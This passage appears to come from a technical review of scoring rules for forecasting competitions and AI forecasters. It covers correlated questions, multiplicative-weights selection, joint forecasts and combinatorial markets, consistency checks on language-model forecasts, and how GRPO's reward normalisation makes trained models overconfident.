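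Witkowski and colleagues' second design, I-ELF, draws a winner for every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most draws, breaking ties at random. Later papers often call this version ELF, which has caused some confusion about which of the two designs correlation affects. With two questions, I-ELF gives each forecaster the same overall chance of winning the prize as ELF does, because someone who wins one draw has a 50% chance of winning the tie-break. The two designs differ once there are three questions.

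With two forecasters and three questions, the third draw decides the prize only if each forecaster has won one of the other two. If the events are linked, the probability of such a split can depend on the answer to the third question. That question's weight then depends on its outcome, even though the organisers never assigned it a weight.

Suppose all three questions must have the same answer. One forecaster believes Yes has probability 0.5 and expects the rival to report 0.9 on each question. By honestly reporting 0.5, the forecaster wins each draw with probability 0.38 if the answer is Yes and 0.78 if it is No. The other two draws split with probability 0.47 if the answer is Yes and 0.34 if it is No, so each draw is more likely to decide the overall winner when the answer is Yes. The forecaster's best report on all three questions is therefore about 0.56 rather than 0.5.

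This raises the chance of winning the prize only from 60.0% to 60.3%. But with 101 questions that share an answer, honest reports win about 50% of the time, while reporting 0.8 throughout wins about 67%. If the forecaster thinks the questions are unrelated, and that rivals' reports on one give no information about another, a split is equally likely after either answer and honest reporting is best again.

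I-ELF is attractive because it almost always picks the most accurate forecaster when there are enough independent questions, but that can take a lot of questions. With 300 questions, the perfect forecaster from the earlier example expects to win 6 draws and each of the 99 hopeless ones about 3, but the luckiest of the 99 will very probably win at least 7.

### Multiplicative weights

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, reduced the number of questions by accepting reports that are nearly honest. They borrowed a method from machine learning called *multiplicative weights*, which picks forecaster i with probability

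exp(η × total of i) / [sum of exp(η × total) over all forecasters].

The totals are in points, and the organisers choose η in advance to set how strongly the selection favours high totals. Suppose three forecasters have average Brier penalties of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 on 100 independent questions, which gives them totals of 85, 80 and 75.

| η | Chance with 85 points | Chance with 80 points | Chance with 75 points | Guaranteed limit on misreporting |
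|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 33.8% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 1 percentage point |
| 0.05 | 41.9% | 32.6% | 25.4% | 20 percentage points |
| 1 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | None |

A small η keeps reports close to honest because, as in evenly matched contests, one question has only a small, nearly linear effect on the chance of winning. A large η comes close to giving the prize to the highest total, which encourages forecasters to gamble.

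The last column gives the limit that defines *approximately truthful*. If a report is further from the forecaster's belief than this limit, some other report gives a better chance of winning, whatever the rivals do. For independent questions, the limit is 4η if η is below 0.25. This guarantee is stronger than one that only limits the gain from lying, since a forecaster might tell large lies for a small gain. However, it assumes that forecasters wouldn't change their beliefs if they saw their rivals' reports, an assumption ELF does not require.

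Frongillo and colleagues also worked out how many independent questions are enough to pick a good winner. They measure accuracy by the average squared distance between a forecaster's beliefs and the true probabilities. The next table shows how many questions are enough for a 95% chance of picking a winner within 0.1 of the best of 100 forecasters on this measure.

| Method | Number of independent questions that is enough |
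|---|---|
| Highest total, if everyone reports honestly | 1,520 |
| Multiplicative weights | 166,000 |
| I-ELF | 444,000 |

For multiplicative weights, the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as it does for the highest total, and no method can improve on that rate. For I-ELF, it grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters.

### Blocks of linked questions

*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* extends the accuracy guarantee for multiplicative weights to questions that are correlated in blocks. Its measure, block correlation, uses two numbers, b and c. Each question has a block of at most b questions, including itself, that can influence it without limit. Learning the answers to all the questions outside the block must change that question's probability by less than c. Blocks can overlap, and influence between questions needn't be mutual.

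Under this condition, the limit on misreporting becomes (3b + 1)η + c, so larger blocks require a smaller η. If ε is the allowed shortfall in accuracy and δ the allowed probability of failure, the paper sets η to ε/(80b) and proves that

400 × b² × ln(8n/δ) / ε²

questions are enough when c is ε/20. For 100 forecasters, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, that comes to about 387,000 questions if b is 1. If b is 10, it is 38.7 million.

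No tournament has nearly this many events. Frongillo and colleagues count the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest. An ε of 0.1 is also a loose standard. If the best forecaster knew every true probability, a winner whose forecasts were typically wrong by about 32 percentage points would still meet it. Reducing ε to 0.02 multiplies the required number of events by 25.

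The formula gives a number of questions that is always enough, but fewer may do, so it can't show that a contest with 300 questions will fail. It is more useful for showing which factors matter most. Going from 100 forecasters to 1,000 raises the number by only 24%, while doubling the size of the blocks quadruples it. The formula may overstate the effect of block size. If the blocks don't overlap, a tournament with m questions contains m/b independent blocks of b questions each, and the number of questions needed should grow roughly in proportion to b.

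Calculating directly from the selection formula gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose 100 forecasters answer 300 independent questions, and one has an average penalty 0.02 lower than the others, who are all equally good. To keep reports within five percentage points of beliefs, the organisers set η at 0.0125. The best forecaster then wins with probability 1.08%, compared with 1% in a plain lottery, and would need about 18,000 questions to win half the time. If the questions come in blocks of ten, with no influence between blocks, the same limit on misreporting requires a smaller η, and the forecaster would need about 140,000 questions. A real tournament that adopted multiplicative weights would therefore have to accept a weak limit on misreporting or pick its winner almost at random.

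The condition on c is also hard to meet. When ε is 0.1, it requires that the answers outside a block change a question's probability by less than half a percentage point. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* suggests treating the local elections in each American state as a block, with c covering national influences, but a national swing could easily change the probabilities in a close race by more than half a point.

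The paper's other example is a series in which each answer tends to repeat the previous one. When a block contains only a question and its two neighbours, the condition holds at this level only if answers repeat less than 55% of the time. The guarantee also requires every forecaster to believe the correlation is limited, so it doesn't cover someone convinced that everything depends on the next election.

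### Correlation that no contest can handle

If all the questions must have the same answer, adding more of them doesn't help organisers pick the better forecaster. Witkowski and colleagues prove this with two forecasters, one who reports 0.4 on every question and one who reports 0.6. Suppose the true probability of Yes is either 0.4 or 0.6, so that one of the two is exactly right. The organisers see either all Yes or all No. Their best rule is to pick the first forecaster after all No and the second after all Yes, which picks the right one only 60% of the time, however many questions there are.

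The earlier example of coins that all have a bias of 1/4 or all have a bias of 3/4 also fails the block condition. The flips outside any small block soon reveal the bias and move the probability from 1/2 to nearly 1/4 or 3/4, so the condition fails for any c below 1/4 unless the block includes almost every flip. If the same flips instead came in separate groups, each with its own bias, every new group would provide new evidence about the forecasters.

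It is also hard to say who the best forecaster is. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, the person who reports 1/2 counts as perfect, and the one who correctly reports 3/4 counts as lucky. If the second person had inside knowledge of the coin, they would deserve to win, but one set of flips isn't enough to distinguish knowledge from luck.

Organisers can avoid part of the problem by asking questions one at a time and revealing each answer before the next forecast, so that forecasters can use earlier results. According to the paper, Frongillo and colleagues' guarantees for this setting still hold if accuracy means closeness to the updated probabilities. Asking questions in sequence is practical when they are daily or weekly, but not when 50 questions all resolve in December.

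### Separate periods for benchmarks

AI benchmarks usually compare systems without awarding a prize, so their organisers can collect evidence from several separate periods before naming a leader, as Paleka and colleagues recommend.

The earlier hidden-coin example shows how much this helps. Each period has a new hidden coin, flipped 100 times, and the final score is the total over all periods. One system always reports the honest 0.5, and another bets on one side of the coin in each period.

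| Number of periods | Chance that the gambler beats the honest system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 6% |

The gambler loses more on a wrong guess than it gains on a right one, so it has to guess correctly in about three quarters of the periods to keep up with the honest system. But if 100 systems gamble independently, about six of them will be ahead of the honest one after ten periods. A large benchmark therefore needs either many more periods or another way to identify the gamblers.

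Publishing each system's score for every period would help reveal gambling. The honest system gets the same score every time, while a gambler's score swings with its guesses. Paleka and colleagues point out that investors report risk-adjusted returns for a similar reason. Benchmark organisers should treat the swings as a warning sign but keep them out of the ranking formula. A score divided by its own variability is no longer a sum of proper scores, so a system could gain by making its results look steady.

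It is hard to find enough separate periods. A fair test on past events can use only what happened after a system's training data ends, and Paleka and colleagues show that developers now release models ever closer to that date. For the newest systems, most of the periods must therefore be in the future. Rounds held a few weeks apart may also depend on the same election or war, so ten rounds may provide much less evidence than ten separate periods would.

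## Asking for joint forecasts and checking consistency

Organisers can ask for a single probability distribution over all combinations of answers to linked questions, instead of scoring the questions one by one. A single distribution is always consistent, and it includes the forecaster's beliefs about how the events are related. However, the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of questions.

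### One distribution instead of several questions

For mutually exclusive outcomes, such as those of the three-way race, a multiple-choice question is enough. For nested questions, the organisers can ask for one distribution over dates, which gives a probability for every deadline.

A joint forecast for two yes-or-no events gives a probability to each of the four possible combinations of outcomes. A forecaster might give 0.50 to a record high without a recession, 0.10 to a record high with one, 0.30 to a recession without a record high, and 0.10 to neither. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the combination that occurs. If there is a record high and no recession, the score is ln 0.50, or −0.693.

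That 0.50 is the probability of a record high, 0.6, multiplied by the probability of no recession given a record high, 0.50/0.6 or 0.833. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln 0.50 = ln 0.6 + ln 0.833 = −0.511 − 0.182.

In general, the score for the table is the score for A plus the score for B given what happened to A. The score can also be split starting with B.

Organisers can therefore collect the whole table by asking for three probabilities: A, B if A happens, and B if A doesn't. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 produce a coherent table. Asking about A, B and "both" is also enough to fill in the table, but forecasters can contradict themselves, for example by reporting 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1.

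The Brier score doesn't split this way. If there is a record high and no recession, this forecaster's squared errors over the four cells add up to 0.36. Someone whose table differs only in giving 0.20 to each of the two cells without a record high gets 0.34. The two disagree only about what would have happened without a record high, yet their penalties differ. The score is still proper, so this difference adds some noise but gives forecasters no reason to misreport.

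### What single probabilities leave out

The next table compares two forecasters who both give each event a probability of 0.6. One thinks the share-price and recession questions are unrelated, and the other thinks the good outcomes tend to happen together.

| Outcome | Score, "unrelated" | Score, "related" |
|---|---|---|
| Both Yes | −1.02 | −0.69 |
| Exactly one Yes | −1.43 | −2.30 |
| Both No | −1.83 | −1.20 |
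| Expected score if the events are unrelated | −1.35 | −1.55 |
| Expected score if they are related | −1.35 | −1.17 |

If the two questions were asked separately, both forecasters would receive the scores in the "unrelated" column. The joint question rewards whichever forecaster is right about the relationship.

Joint forecasts also reduce the gain from gambling on a shared cause. In the hidden-coin example, the honest forecaster had to report 0.5 for every flip when the questions were separate. In a joint forecast, the same person can give equal probability to a series biased towards heads and one biased towards tails. Over 100 flips, a gambler who picks the right side then expects to lead by about 0.7 points instead of 5.7, while one who picks the wrong side expects to trail by about 22 instead of 17. The gambler's chance of beating the honest forecaster over ten separate periods falls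 from 6% to about 0.1%, but the chance in a single period is still about one half.

With the logarithmic score, the organisers can ask about one flip at a time and reveal each result before the next forecast. The scores for these forecasts add up to exactly the score for the joint forecast, so nobody has to write down a probability for every possible series. An honest forecaster reports 1/2 for heads on the first flip and, if it lands heads, 5/9 for heads on the second.

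When all questions resolve at the same time, forecasters must give the conditional probabilities in advance. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, so a table covering every combination is practical only for small sets of questions.

### Markets in combinations of events

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the *market scoring rule* as a way for many people to share the work of building a joint forecast. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the method. Anyone may change the single current report, and whoever changes it receives the score of the new report minus the score of the old one.

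Suppose the current report is the "unrelated" table, and a trader replaces it with the "related" one. The trader gains 0.33 if both answers are Yes and 0.63 if both are No, but loses 0.88 if exactly one is Yes. If the trader's table is right, the expected gain is 0.18. The next trader starts from the new table. The intermediate payments cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first report and the last.

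Under the logarithmic rule, a joint market covering every combination of answers costs the sponsor no more than separate markets on each question. At $100 per point, a sponsor who believes the "related" table and expects traders to learn the answers would expect to pay $135 for two separate markets and $117 for a joint one. The joint market is cheaper because the sponsor's opening report already includes the relationship between the questions, so traders have less to add.

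Hanson also proved that only the logarithmic rule keeps conditional bets local. Under this rule, a bet that it will rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday doesn't change the probability of rain on Monday. This is useful when people know about different subjects. Someone who understands how a recession affects share prices can improve that part of the forecast without taking a position on whether a recession will happen.

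The prices are hard to compute. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a market on which American states a presidential candidate will win, which has 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) possible results. It proves that computing exact prices under the logarithmic rule is *#P-hard*, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to problems for which even finding one can be very difficult. This is true even in a horse-race market where traders may bet only on which horse finishes in which position. *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the result to a wider class of automated markets.

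Approximate prices bring a different risk. In *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, Hanson (2003) notes that errors in calculating probabilities can turn the market into a "money pump" that traders can exploit for a sure profit.

Working markets keep the calculation manageable by using a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which questions depend directly on which others. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two markets built this way. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with roughly 100 claims about foreign events at a time and roughly 300 users a month. Its successor, SciCast, was designed for roughly 1,000 claims about science and technology.

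A market like this suits an organiser who wants one good joint forecast. It is less suitable for ranking forecasters, because each person's profit depends on how good the market's forecast was when they arrived.

### Measuring inconsistency

Tournaments that ask questions separately can still check whether the answers are consistent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster's probabilities. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market that uses the logarithmic scoring rule, so the measure is also the improvement in total logarithmic score that the forecaster could guarantee by switching to consistent probabilities.

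For an event and its opposite, with reports p and q, the measure is

−2 × ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

The inconsistency measure is zero when p and q, the probabilities reported for an event and its negation, add up to 1. Reports of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a violation. Reports of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to 0.1 away from 1, but they give 0.057 because the logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

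Their ten checks cover opposites, paraphrases, entailment, several combinations of "and" and "or", and conditional probabilities. One tests whether the probability of A equals the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by the chance of B. They applied the checks to eight AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most of these forecasters answered 5,000 groups of linked questions, with a separate query for each question. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, exceeded the threshold on more than half of the pairs of opposites.

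To see whether consistency was correlated with accuracy, they compared these results with Brier scores on two sets of resolved questions, one from forecasting platforms and one based on news articles. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, platform questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|
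| Conditional probability check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" check | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Opposites check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "Or" check | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

As the last row shows, errors on a test unrelated to forecasting predicted the Brier scores almost as well as the ten checks together, so much of the correlation may arise simply because better models do better at everything. A second measure, which compares each contradiction with the random noise expected from a forecaster who estimates probabilities by simulation, did better overall (0.85 and 0.66). But each correlation comes from little more than a dozen forecasters, and with ten checks to choose from, the highest figure probably overstates how well that check would work if repeated.

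### AI forecasters in 2026

Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, about the next day's return on a stock. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and, for each of 100 stock-date pairs, asked separately about all 14 events that can be built from those ranges.

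In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two together. Buying a third of a unit of each separate bet and selling a third of a unit of the combined bet would guarantee a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked. The average guaranteed profit across all cases ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent.

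The models differed a hundredfold in coherence, but their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Coherence therefore separated these models more clearly than accuracy did, though the rankings by coherence and by Brier score largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would distort their Brier scores.

Andrews and Sarkar studied one model, GPT-OSS-120B, in more detail. It became less coherent when they added questions about two stocks or two days together. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a user's gut feeling that the probability was 70%, increased the inconsistency up to tenfold. But when they asked about all 14 events in one query, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

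*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found the same pattern with questions based on ForecastBench. In separate chats, the three models' forecasts were inconsistent in more than half of the scenarios for almost every rule of probability. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4.

The problem can be severe when several AI components share a task without seeing one another's answers. In an example from Kotawala (2026), four components each estimated the probability of a different outcome from a set of four mutually exclusive ones, and their estimates added up to 2.50.

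A consistency score therefore depends heavily on how the organisers ask the questions. If one system answers them separately and another sees them together, their consistency scores are weak evidence of which one forecasts better. Organisers should ask linked questions together if they want coherent forecasts, or separately if they want to use inconsistency as a warning sign.

### Correcting reports before scoring

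Organisers could also replace contradictory reports with the nearest coherent set. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) explains that a theorem by Predd and colleagues guarantees that this improves the total score if the distance measure matches the scoring rule.

The guarantee can fail with a different distance. For example, if the treaty doesn't enter into force by either deadline, applying the correction that matches the logarithmic score to the contradictory reports of 0.95 and 0.55 raises the total Brier penalty from 1.21 to 1.37.

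Correction doesn't give a forecaster with coherent beliefs any reason to misreport. It doesn't change their honest reports, which are already coherent, and no other set of scored reports has a better expected total. However, other reports may do equally well, in which case the score is proper but not strictly proper. In the three-way race, the Brier correction subtracts 0.10 from each of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35, so those reports get the same score as honest reports of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Organisers who correct reports should publish the corrected versions, since the originals may not be what anyone believes.

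The guarantee also covers only the total over the linked questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* gives the example of a forecaster who reports 0.40 for a candidate winning by at least 1% and 0.50 for winning by at least 5%. The correction moves both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this improves the second report but makes the first worse.

This matters when some of the linked questions don't count towards the score. The same paper tested corrections on 1,587 ForecastBench questions answered by a GPT-5.1 forecaster with web search. For each question, another AI system wrote roughly six related questions, which were used in the correction but didn't count towards the Brier score. The table shows how several methods changed the forecasts, with negative numbers for improvements.

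| Method | Brier score | Violations on nested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent set | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile the probabilities | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −53% |
| Model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −83% |
| The same, without a consistency target in training | −9.7% | −37% |
| The same, with the target but without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% | −79% |

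Perfect consistency brought little or no gain in accuracy. The trained model did best when it could read the reasoning behind the forecasts, and dropping the consistency target did not significantly change its Brier score. A version that saw ten forecasts of the same question, instead of forecasts of related questions, improved the score by 8.9%. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to have come from learning to use the reasoning rather than from removing contradictions.

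Paleka and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-4o-mini. They generated questions linked to each original one, corrected the answers and kept only the corrected answer to the original. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measured the share of statements a model judged correctly. Correction raised that share by 8.5 percentage points for pairs of opposites but lowered it by 3.3 for pairs of paraphrases. The theorem doesn't rule out such a loss, because right-or-wrong accuracy is not a proper score.

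A trained reconciler can also change reports that were already coherent, so if the organisers apply one, a forecaster might gain by anticipating the change. Developers can safely use one before they submit their forecasts, but organisers should use only corrections that leave coherent reports unchanged.

### A penalty for inconsistency

Organisers could instead add a penalty for contradictions to the ordinary score:

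total penalty = Brier total + c × inconsistency,

where c is a positive number they choose in advance. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends a measure like the guaranteed betting profit, which is zero exactly when the reports are coherent. A standard optimisation method can calculate it without knowing any outcomes.

Adding a penalty for inconsistency to the Brier total keeps honesty the unique best strategy for anyone with coherent beliefs, because their honest reports have the lowest expected Brier total and receive no penalty. The penalty should grow gradually with the size of the inconsistency rather than be fixed for any contradiction, because rounding alone can make honest reports inconsistent. For example, if three candidates have equal chances, rounding each probability to 0.33 gives a total of 0.99.

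A proper score already penalises contradictions, so an extra consistency term is most useful while the outcomes are unknown. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 consistency checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028, so that developers can test long-range forecasters now.

Consistency can't replace accuracy, because uninformative answers can be consistent. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes the checks on opposites, paraphrases and averages over a second event. A check on three mutually exclusive outcomes catches this strategy, since they can't each have a probability of 50%. But no consistency check can catch a forecaster who gives one complete description of the future a probability of 1, because, as Andrews and Sarkar note, such a forecaster is coherent on every possible set of questions.

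Training on real outcomes doesn't improve every kind of consistency either. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the checks of Paleka and colleagues to the small model Qwen3-8B before and after training on resolved questions. The guaranteed betting profit fell by 15% overall and by 75% on the "and" check, but it rose by 46% on the check for opposites, so a leaderboard based only on that check would have ranked the trained model lower.

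### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

Consistency has a better record as a way of combining forecasts. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, describe a method that first corrects each person's reports and then takes a weighted average, giving less weight to people whose reports needed larger corrections. One common formula for the weight is

exp(−β × distance moved),

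where β controls how strongly the average favours coherent people.

Suppose one forecaster gives the treaty coherent probabilities of 0.30 by the end of 2027 and 0.50 by the end of 2028, and another gives 0.95 and 0.55. The correction moves the second forecaster's reports to 0.75 each, a distance of 0.28. For 2027, a plain average of the corrected reports is 0.525. With β at 1, the second forecaster's weight is 0.75 and the combined probability is 0.49. With β at 10, the weight is 0.06 and the combined probability is 0.33.

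Earlier studies had found that coherence weights improved combined forecasts of sports results, economic events and American presidential elections. Collins and colleagues reanalysed six experiments, two with 58 students who judged general-knowledge statements and four with 2,858 people who estimated probabilities from statistical information. Coherence weighting improved accuracy on both kinds of task. All the reports in the comparison had already been corrected to remove contradictions, so the improvement came from identifying better judges.

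They measured accuracy by absolute error, which favours extreme answers on true-or-false statements. But Karvetski and co-authors had earlier analysed the general-knowledge data using the Brier score and also found an improvement.

Collins and colleagues found that weights that strongly favoured the most coherent people sometimes made the combined forecast less accurate, as one would expect when a few people replace a crowd. A person's coherence on one task also did little to predict their accuracy on another. Weighting by coherence helped less when the questions were asked in a way that made coherence trivial, which is another reason to ask AI systems the linked questions in separate sessions if the answers will determine the weights.

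Organisers can give more coherent forecasters more weight in the combined forecast without changing anyone's individual score, so the incentive to report honestly stays the same. If they also rewarded forecasters for their influence on the combined forecast, forecasters could gain weight by submitting coherent reports they didn't believe.

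## Using a multi-question score to train AI forecasters

Developers can use a score to train AI forecasters as well as to judge them. They take questions whose answers are known, ask a language model for forecasts based only on information from before the answers were known, and adjust the model so that forecasts like the better-scoring ones become more likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, and the score is the *reward*. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, this training raised the score of the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models. On the same scale, forecasting 18.8% on every question earns 22.3.

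A reward affects a model in training much as an incentive affects a person. Training makes the model more likely to report whichever forecasts earn the highest expected reward, whether or not they are honest. Organisers can publish the scoring rule that human forecasters will face, but a training method may change the rule after developers have chosen it.

### How GRPO changes the reward

Many developers use *group relative policy optimisation*, or GRPO, which works through each question as follows:

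1. The model writes several answers, typically 4 to 16, each ending in a probability.
2. The developers score every answer against the outcome.
3. They subtract the group's average reward from each reward.
4. They divide the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. They adjust the model to make answers with positive results more likely and answers with negative results less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

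Subtracting the mean reward is harmless because it doesn't change the direction of the average training update, though with four answers it shrinks the update by a quarter. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the incentives, for the same reason that standardising human forecasters' scores does. All the answers to a question share one outcome, and the spread of their rewards depends on that outcome.

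Suppose the evidence supports a probability p, the sampled reports cluster around r, and one of them is slightly higher, at r + d. Under the Brier score, that report gains about 2(1 − r)d over a report of r if the answer is Yes and loses about 2rd if it is No. The average push towards the higher report is

p × 2(1 − r)d − (1 − p) × 2rd = 2d(p − r).

This is positive when r is below p, negative when r is above p, and zero when they are equal, so training without the division converges to the honest report.

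If the reports have a standard deviation of s, the rewards have one of about 2(1 − r)s after a Yes and 2rs after a No. Dividing by these cancels the factors 1 − r and r, and the average push becomes

p × d/s − (1 − p) × d/s = (d/s)(2p − 1).

The average training update does not depend on the current report r. If p is above one half, it raises reports until they reach 1, even when they are already too high. If p is below one half, it lowers them to 0. When p is exactly one half, the average update is zero, so a model that answers 0.9 to every coin toss gets no correction.

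The next table shows the calculation for p = 0.6 and two sampled reports. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

| Sampled reports | Push towards the higher report after Yes | Push after No | Average push without division | Average push with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
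| 0.45 and 0.55 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.2 |
| 0.55 and 0.65 | +0.04 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 and 0.85 | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.2 |
| 0.85 and 0.95 | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.2 |

The division acts as a question weight, multiplying the rewards by 1/[2(1 − r)s] after a Yes and by 1/(2rs) after a No. Both factors contain 1/s, which gives extra weight to questions on which the samples nearly agree but doesn't change the best report. The remaining factors, 1/(1 − r) and 1/r, make a Yes count r/(1 − r) times as much as a No.

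The formula for outcome-dependent weights then gives the odds of the best report as the true odds multiplied by that ratio. With p = 0.6 and samples around 0.6, those odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of about 0.69. Once the samples have moved to 0.69, the best report is 0.77, and after that 0.84. The best report stays above the samples until they reach 1.

Switching to another proper score doesn't help, because the slope of any smooth score cancels in the same way when the reports are close together, leaving the incentive that absolute error would give. Weighting the outcomes doesn't fix the reward either. *AlphaBet* shows that multiplying every reward after one outcome by a constant leaves the divided rewards unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny number that developers add to avoid dividing by zero.

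With more than two possible answers, the distortion can take other forms. *AlphaBet* proves that for large groups, the target is each answer's probability divided by the spread of rewards when that answer is correct, rescaled to add up to 1. In the three-way race with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, if the rewards vary twice as much when the favourite wins as when either rival does, the target becomes 0.25, 0.44 and 0.31, which puts the favourite last.

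The bias may not appear at the start of training. If a model's reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rewards vary equally whether the outcome is Yes or No, and the division does no harm. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) calculated in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that as the reports gather above one half, the division increasingly shrinks the penalty for a wrong Yes, which pushes the reports higher still.

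### Training with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on simulated questions with known probabilities. They sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, each with its own chance of Yes, and used the logarithmic score as the reward to train a minimal model to choose a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. With the division, the model learned to give 0.01 for every category with a chance below one half and 0.99 for every category with a chance above it. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the results of real laboratory experiments to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

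In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward, and tested it on 1,265 later ones. *AlphaBet* used 1,028 Polymarket events and a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. It compared training with and without the division under two rewards, keeping everything else the same.

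The table shows the results. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The Brier scores in the last two rows add up the errors on all the options, so they can reach 2.

| Training data | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
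| Polymarket, Turtel and colleagues | Forecasts in the top or bottom tenth of the scale | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Polymarket, *AlphaBet*, Brier reward | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Polymarket, *AlphaBet*, logarithmic reward | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The first figure is almost exactly the 0.24 expected from the derivation. If the true chances are spread evenly, those below one half average 0.25, which is 0.24 above a report of 0.01. The effect on real data is also large, although these groups had only 4 or 16 samples and the general proofs assume many more. GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.731 before any training, so training with the division made it a worse forecaster.

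Some Polymarket questions deserve extreme answers, so a high share of extreme forecasts doesn't by itself show overconfidence. But Turtel and colleagues also found the model answering exactly 0 for events that were merely unlikely. In *AlphaBet*'s comparison using the Brier reward, the model trained with the division gave 121 unusable answers out of 3,188, against 3 for the model trained without it, and each counted as the worst possible score. Leaving those answers out roughly halves the gap between the models. With the logarithmic reward, unusable answers were rare in both versions, and nearly all of the gap comes from worse probabilities.

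A developer who tracked only right-or-wrong accuracy would mistakenly think the model was learning normally. Accuracy was 75% in both versions of the simulation and 67% and 68% in the gene experiments, and *AlphaBet* found no significant difference either.

Not dividing by the spread eliminated the overconfidence in the simulation and nearly eliminated it in the gene experiments. Two older methods that never divide by the spread, *PPO* and *RLOO*, had the same effect. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction of it, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other samples. PPO's calibration error was 0.005 in the simulation and 0.038 in the gene experiments, and RLOO's was 0.002 and 0.040.

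Removing the division also caused some of the model's answers to Polymarket questions to switch between English and Chinese or turn into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such answers and extended the training set to about 100,000 questions, most of them computer-generated. After this training, still without the division, the model's Brier score was 0.192, down from 0.215 before training, and its calibration error was 0.054, down from 0.089. Market prices were still much more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.151.

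Several later projects leave out the division, including *Future-as-Label* (2026) and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. The choice of score then matters again, even among proper scores. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions with five different proper scores and tested it on 965 others. The Brier and logarithmic rewards both lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to about 0.165. Its calibration error fell from 0.110 to 0.057 with the Brier reward and 0.043 with the logarithmic one. A score that concentrates on reports near one half lowered the Brier score only to 0.173 and the calibration error only to 0.095.

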